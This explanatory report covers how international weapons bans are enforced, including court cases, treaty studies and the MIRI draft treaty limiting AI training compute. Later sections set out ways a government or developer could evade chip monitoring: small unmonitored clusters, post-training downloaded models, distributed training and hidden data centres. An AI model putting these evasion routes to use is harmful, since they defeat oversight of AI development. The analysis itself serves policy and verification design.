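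| What changed | Eight-year freeze, then a nuclear arsenal | A few years of limits, then uranium nobody can account for | Declared stock destroyed, gas attacks continued | Emissions returned to their earlier level |

CFC-11 is the clearest success and also the easiest case. The violators were private companies, and Beijing gained little from protecting them. In the other three cases the government itself had broken the rules, for reasons it thought vital to its survival. Late detection also mattered less for CFC-11, because five years of extra emissions delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, while a state that hides a bomb programme for five years may finish the bomb. How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on the breakout time.

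Finding a violation early doesn't help if the violator or its ally can block the response. The IAEA's Board and the chemical convention's parties could rule against a state with powerful allies because no member had a veto. But they could impose only weak penalties themselves, and stronger ones required the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto them. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but only because all five permanent members had agreed to it in advance. None of them would be likely to accept such a rule for itself.

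Other states must also be willing to keep up a response for years, even when it harms their own interests. European refiners gave up Iranian oil in 2012, when they could buy oil elsewhere. China would not risk North Korea's collapse, and Russia stopped supporting sanctions once it needed North Korean weapons.

A violator also needs to expect that it will be better off if it returns to compliance. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for reactors and oil, Iran limited enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, and Assad surrendered his declared chemicals to avoid an attack. That expectation is easy to destroy. Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits when the United States restored sanctions, so Iranian leaders had little reason to trust the next offer. A threat of force can also give a state a reason to comply, since it escapes the attack by complying. After an attack, that incentive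 is gone unless the attacker can credibly promise to stop, and by November 2026 Iran was demanding such a promise before it would let the inspectors back in.

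## Whether a binding court would change the result

People who think bans like these are worthless often argue that states break a ban when nobody can judge them, so a ban will fail without a court that has binding jurisdiction.

States do not always break bans when nobody can judge them. Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, although no court could have judged them for it. Bodies other than courts can also judge states. The IAEA's Board ruled against North Korea, which went on to build nuclear weapons anyway.

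A binding court can judge a violator, but its judgment changes the result only if the violator obeys it or other states act on it. Governments have tested this several times at the International Court of Justice, in disputes about nuclear weapons and war.

### French nuclear tests

From 1966 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued at the International Court of Justice to stop the tests. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over national defence, so the two countries also relied on a 1928 treaty on settling disputes peacefully. France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction, and sent nobody to the hearings.

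The International Court of Justice's summary of both cases, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, reports that on 22 June 1973 the Court issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the cases were pending. France held another series of tests that July and August, and one more between June and September 1974. At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether interim orders were binding, and the Court did not rule that they are until 2001.

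During 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would test only underground once that year's series was over. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France, even though France had received nothing in return and Australia and New Zealand thought the statements left room for more tests. The Court said that there was no dispute left to decide because the two countries now had what they wanted. It never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

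France kept its promise and tested only underground until it stopped testing in 1996. But it had carried out two series of tests despite the interim order, and it had other reasons to change. When France first announced the change, in June 1974, it said that its weapons programme had reached a stage where underground testing was possible. New Zealand had sent navy ships to the test area, Australian trade unions had boycotted French goods, and France had just elected a new president. The lawsuits added to this pressure, though nobody can say by how much. The judgment's clearest effect was to make the new policy a legal obligation that a later French government could not simply drop.

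### Nicaragua against the United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice of any change. But three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American countries from that jurisdiction with immediate effect.

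After the Court decided that it could hear the case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings. In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it owed compensation. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

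Congress approved $100 million for the Contras that same year. It ended military aid in 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan explain that change better than the judgment, which Washington had openly rejected. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to the United States, dropped the claim for compensation. Nicaragua had won a binding ruling on almost everything it asked for, but the ruling did little to change American conduct.

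### The Marshall Islands and Ukraine

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine countries with nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six did not consent, so the cases against them went no further.

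In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases. It held that there had been no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that it opposed their conduct in particular. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. Although Britain had won, a few months later it changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took part, which made another such case hard to bring.

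When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine could not sue over the invasion directly, because Russia had never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. Ukraine instead sued under the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined and which sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. Russia had justified the invasion by accusing Ukraine of genocide, so Ukraine asked the Court to declare the accusation false and the invasion unlawful. On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine filed the case, the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting.

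Russia kept fighting despite the order. In 2024 the Court decided that the Genocide Convention allowed it to rule only on whether Ukraine had committed genocide, not on whether the invasion was lawful. The order also did little to bring about outcasting, because the United States and the European Union had imposed heavy sanctions before the Court issued it.

States do obey the Court in other circumstances. In 1994 it awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert that Libya had occupied since the 1970s, and Libyan troops left within four months. Libya had already lost a war with Chad and had agreed to send the dispute to the Court. The ruling let Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, give up the land without appearing to surrender to a weaker neighbour. A ruling like this helps when both governments want to end a dispute, but a government running a secret weapons programme usually wants to continue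 it.

### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has come closer than any other worldwide body to a compulsory court for disputes between states. From 1995 any member could bring another before a panel, and the loser could appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body. A ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to restrict trade with it. Members brought more than 500 complaints in the first 25 years, and losing governments usually changed the policies at issue.

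Every WTO member had to agree to each appointment to the Appellate Body. The United States complained that the judges missed deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 only one judge was left, and an appeal needs three. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022, after losing a case that the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and others have set up their own appeals system, but it covers only the WTO members that join it.

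The United States did not have to leave the WTO or defy a judgment to do this. Any court needs new judges and a budget. If one member can block either, it can eventually stop the court from hearing cases, even if the court's jurisdiction is compulsory.

### What the comparative studies measure

These cases involve powerful states that cared a great deal about the outcome, so they may make courts look weaker than they are. Statistical studies cover far more treaties and countries, but they face a selection problem because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep.

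The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman summarise these findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

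The researchers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement mechanisms (such as financial sanctions or expulsion), complaint mechanisms (which judge grievances), oversight, and transparency. Only enforcement mechanisms seemed to make treaties more effective. A court resembles a complaint mechanism more than an enforcement mechanism, so these results give little support to the idea that a ban needs a court. They do not rule it out, because many complaint bodies, unlike a binding court, can only make recommendations.

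Trade is not a clear exception, even though the WTO had compulsory judges. Poirier and Hoffman report that the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less child labour and easier migration, two of the largest benefits among studies of social and civil liberties. Under that agreement, a losing government could block a ruling against itself.

How well the synthesis handles selection depends mostly on the studies it combines. The research protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a plan to compare results by study design, in case weaker methods distorted them. That would not solve another selection problem, because negotiators choose which treaties get penalties. If governments accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, treaties with penalties will have better records even if the penalties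 do nothing. Comparing treaties with and without penalties therefore cannot fully support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Morrow's research on the laws of war measures conduct directly. Of the 947 scores he based on evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none. Enemies usually complied to a similar degree, and were more than one level apart on his four-level scale in only 76 of 1,066 comparisons.

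In the raw figures, countries that had ratified a treaty behaved much like those that had not. A difference appeared once Morrow allowed for other factors, such as the area of law and whether the country was a democracy. When both enemies had ratified, each responded 28% to 162% more strongly to the other's violations than in other cases. Democracies that had ratified complied more than those that had not. For other governments, ratification made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too.

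Enemies influence each other's conduct, so Morrow used an instrumental variable, a prediction of one country's conduct built from factors that the other's conduct should not affect. This helps to separate response from coincidence, but it does not solve the selection problem.

Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* reports that about 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Ratification cannot explain the whole difference, since the Nazi government was also fighting a war of racial extermination in the east. Chilton adds that, in Morrow's theory, a treaty works by revealing what each government is willing to do, so pressing reluctant governments to ratify makes ratification less informative.

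An experiment can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning the information people receive. Chilton ran a survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. But the experiment measured public opinion, which governments at war do not always follow.

The best statistical evidence for a weapons ban concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 earlier studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account more directly for the possibility that countries uninterested in nuclear weapons were more likely to join. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in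 a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They put the chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

This method accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide its plans, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be very large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any method can fully isolate the treaty's effect.

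If the estimate is even roughly right, a ban can have a large effect without a compulsory court. The estimate does not show that a promise alone would have worked, because joining the treaty also brought inspections, access to civilian nuclear technology and the risk of sanctions.

### Mistakes, incapacity and cheating

How much a court could help depends partly on why states break treaties. Abram Chayes, one of Nicaragua's lawyers in its case against the United States, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally try to keep their treaties, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore favoured reporting, consultation and technical help over punishment.

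George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow, meaning they require little that states would not have done anyway. Deep treaties require large changes, so states gain more by cheating on them, and preventing it takes stronger penalties. Suppose a state gains 1 by cheating on a shallow treaty and 20 by cheating on a deep one (the numbers are invented). If detection is certain, a penalty of 5 will deter cheating on the shallow treaty but not on the deep one.

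Each account fits part of the record. Russia was late to end CFC production largely because it lacked money, as the Chayeses would expect. The Soviet germ weapons programme and Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment were deliberate, and advice would not have ended them. The Chayeses may be right about most breaches, but those a weapons ban has to prevent are mainly the deliberate ones that worried Downs and his colleagues.

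A court can settle what unclear wording means, which would help with honest disagreements, but it cannot pay to close a factory. Its ruling against a deliberate cheater matters only if a penalty follows.

### Whether judges should be independent

Eric Posner doubts that governments obey international law except when it suits them, and in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* he reads Morrow's findings on the laws of war the same way. In a 2005 article, he and John Yoo applied similar reasoning to courts. They argued that judges help when two states want a dispute settled and choose the judges themselves, because the judges then have reason to find a solution both can accept. They expected states to ignore or abandon independent judges, who may follow their own ideals or the interests of other countries.

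Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter answered Posner and Yoo that states create independent courts because others are more likely to believe a government's promise when that government cannot choose the judge. They pointed to the European courts, whose rulings governments usually follow, and argued that Posner and Yoo had set aside some of the best evidence by treating these courts as special. They also thought that states limit what judges can do through appointments, budgets and the wording of treaties, an arrangement they called "constrained independence".

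The WTO's history has evidence for both sides. Governments used its independent judges heavily for more than two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that states avoid such courts. Then the United States decided that the judges had gone too far and stopped the court by blocking appointments. The European courts are a poor model for a worldwide weapons ban because they depend on ties that rival military powers don't have. National judges apply many of their rulings, and members of the European Union would lose a great deal by leaving.

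### What a court could add to a ban

A court could still determine authoritatively what happened and whether it broke the rules. Its finding would help with outcasting, because governments would have more than a rival's accusation to act on. It could also clear a wrongly accused state, which the biological convention had no means of doing in 2022.

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the accused state's consent. The opinion binds nobody, but it gives the Court's view of the law. The Assembly requested one on nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the Court advised that using them would generally be unlawful. But it said it could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake, the case nuclear powers care about most.

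Findings of fact are harder, because the Court has no inspectors and depends mainly on what the parties give it. In the Nicaragua case, the judges could use American officials' public statements about their support for the Contras. If the United States had been able to sue the Soviet Union in 1980 over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, the evidence that later disproved the Soviet explanation would still have been inside the Soviet Union. The judges might well have ruled that the United States had not proved its case, which would have given the Soviet germ weapons programme better cover than it already had.

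Requiring states to accept a court can also keep the most important ones out of a ban. France ended its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1974, during the dispute over its nuclear tests, and the United States did the same during the Nicaragua case. Russia and China do not accept that jurisdiction either. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does, and it has excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons. Some of the five would probably refuse to join a ban that required them all to accept binding judgment.

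## What a ban on dangerous AI training would prohibit

As of November 2026, no international agreement limits the size of AI training runs. The United States and China reached several understandings about AI during the year, and Trump signed an accord with American technology companies, but these deal with other matters.

### The agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

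At most, this is a declaratory ban on one use of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The governments also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much the human must do. The Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military use, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. An earlier understanding was firmer in that both governments reported it. In November 2024 they said that Xi and President Joe Biden wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

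Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). By China's account, Xi said the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). A channel may help officials warn each other about an accident, but it does not limit what either country may build.

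The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement with industry, not between states. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

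Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. On the day of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect their competition over AI.

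In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI was safe and the public supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the appeal. A month earlier, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying the most advanced models without federal testing. The bill would not restrict the training of those models.

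### Why proposals limit computation

A model is dangerous because of what it can do, which developers find out by testing it after training. By then someone could steal or copy it, so a ban on training needs a limit that developers can check before they start. Most proposals therefore limit computation, which developers can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run.

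*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals, a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

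The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An oversized training run would be a violation whatever its purpose, just as a national enrichment plant would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946.

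Training computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better data or methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Arms control has used imperfect proxies before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, partly to hinder the development of larger warheads.

Proposals and laws set very different thresholds for training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train the model. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and limit how fast a finished model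 may run.

The last column of the table shows how many H100 chips it would take to reach each limit in 30 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Training computation | Source of the limit | Rule above it | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | About 10 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models | About 100 |
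| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on all training | About 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Safety duties, no ban | About 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre | Ban on all training | About 1 million |

Aguirre's limit was above the largest known training runs when he proposed it. It would have stopped runs from growing much further without forbidding anything developers had already done. The MIRI limit is a thousand times lower and would forbid developers from repeating much of their past work. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which took more than ten times the computation the MIRI limit would allow.

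Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

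Under the draft, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a larger run, the developer would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, so a French university would need both American and Chinese consent. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the monitors could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

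The lower ban, at 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, further training that adapts an existing model, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not recall the downloaded copies, but it could forbid large changes to them.

The draft allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that officials judge safe. Some of these training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. People could also keep using existing models in monitored data centres.

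An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement. The Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of the technical body. The technical body would track chips, review training runs and keep the list of approved methods. Its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

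The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's wording appears to let either government block a challenge inspection of its own sites. It is weaker here than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single state can stop an inspection.

Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, its nearest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore allows only members that accept monitoring to own large numbers of AI chips, which gives other states a reason to join.

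Members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to a well-funded university laboratory's. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

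The draft also limits research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for spreading a training run over many sites to escape monitoring. The limits extend to research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would classify each line of research as "controlled", meaning open to its review, or "banned". Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and each would need an agency to penalise researchers who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

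### What 16 chips could do

The limit on clusters is meant to keep owners of unmonitored chips from carrying out a forbidden training run. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. The time they need to reach the monitoring threshold is

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.

The ban on training begins at a hundred times as much computation, which would take the same chips about five years. The owner would probably do better to buy newer chips before then.

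Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. They assume the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at 50% of that maximum instead of 40%. A patient government might accept a two-year wait.

The ban on post-training is easier to evade. 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower speed and about ten weeks at the faster speed. So someone could download an existing model and use chips that the draft does not require anyone to monitor to modify it beyond the legal limit. Scher and colleagues say the limit on clusters might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but that would only double these times.

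### Why the limits would have to fall

Researchers need less computation to produce a given ability as they find better training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Scher and colleagues round this to falling to a third each year.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the MIRI limit. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches 10²⁴ after *t* years, where

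3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2.

After a little over four years, a legal, monitored training run could produce the ability that the treaty was meant to prevent. The limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP over that period to give the same protection.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so a hundredfold drop could take about three to eight years. They measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which is only loosely related to whether a model is dangerous. More recent methods may have sped up progress. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the hundredfold drop would take two years.

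Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. The technical body could plan for a steady decline in that need, but another invention like the transformer might make its thresholds obsolete before it could lower them.

The limit on clusters would have to fall as well. If it fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so within about five years officials would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they propose restricting research.

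Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small facility looks much like any other building. A ban that governments can enforce in its first year might therefore become unenforceable later, even if nobody has broken it.

### Objections

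The most immediate objection to a ban is that it would sacrifice the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, and add that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They reply that people could keep using today's models, that specialised work in fields such as medicine could continue, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far too high. This reply is less convincing to people who think extinction is less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most put the chance lower. Someone who puts it at one in a million could reasonably decide that a ban lasting decades would do more harm than good.

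The limits on research raise a different problem, because they would forbid people to publish and teach ideas. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violated freedom of speech. Scientists have also restricted their own research. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to carry out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

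AI research would be harder to restrict. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies and suggest that a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the rules narrow. But a method for training a medical model with less computation may also work for a general one. Officials would have to judge what the research was likely to lead to, which would bring back much of the uncertainty that the limit on computation removes.

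Critics also fear that governments would use the monitoring of chips and researchers to strengthen their control over citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give a few people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral control as safeguards. But the United States and China would be the only members of the Council, so citizens of other countries would have little influence over how officials used those powers.

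Another objection is that a training limit does not count improvements made after training. A model may solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer, or if someone gives it better instructions and tools. The draft restricts research into such improvements but is designed mainly to stop new training. Scher and colleagues admit that if existing models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people used them, which would require more intrusive inspection. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to make this necessary. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that judgement may be out of date.

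Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks such controls are premature. In 2024 he argued that researchers needed a hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling machines smarter than humans. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that delay lets more chips spread and makes a later ban harder to verify.

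LeCun also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, limiting their training would mean giving up useful products while doing little to prevent superintelligence, which might come from a different method that needs far less computation. The draft would let officials restrict research into other methods too, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would fail if a method that needed few chips succeeded.

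They also acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt the draft, and MIRI suggests working toward it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits. The channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any plan to notify each other of training runs.

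## Finding chips that have not been declared

Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would declare their data centres and inspectors would watch them, but a government that meant to cheat would train its model at an undeclared site. The other members would therefore worry about hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that nobody has declared to the inspecting body.

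Inspectors could search for secret data centres or follow chips from the factories that make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend doing both but expect following the chips to be more reliable. Very few factories make the chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

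### A handful of factories

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from a production process that probably only two or three plants can run. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. A factory then joins the processor and the memory into one unit, a step called packaging. TSMC dominates packaging too, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative of comparable scale.

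Some production lines that make AI chips also make phone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the two kinds of chip apart. AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory, and they have circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in training.

Chip production is concentrated, but China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Taiwan is a convenient place to inspect, but inspections there are politically difficult because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

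### From the factory to a registered site

Under the draft, monitoring would begin at the factories that make processors and memory and continue through packaging, testing, assembly into servers, sale and shipping, until the chips were installed at a registered site. An owner who later wanted to move them would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, since an owner might otherwise report chips as broken and then repair them.

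Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The rule for manufacturing equipment would be stricter, with each sale needing the consent of the whole Executive Council, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined the agreement, built a factory and then left could go on making them for much longer. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent any member from building up a stockpile that would shorten its breakout time.

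Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such a system would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips because the work is too complex and the plant too large. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes another proposal for joint American and Chinese control of chips, which assumes that untrackable computing capacity will not become feasible for about ten years.

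### Gathering the existing chips

Controls on new chips do not cover the millions already sold. By the draft's 120-day deadline, each member would also have to submit a register of its clusters above the 16-chip limit. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Members would update it at least every 90 days.

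Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could keep operating where they are, with added cameras and security, but owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site.

The 120-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the draft's appendix, in which Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. They do not expect registration to reach clusters of about 16 until the second year.

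Owners might also try to stay under the limit by keeping chips in several places and linking them. The draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes that speed as slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

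Once inspectors know where chips are, they need to be sure that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to check. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras, which they could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message went out must come from within 1,000 km of the server. Other governments would learn roughly where the chip was without entering the building.

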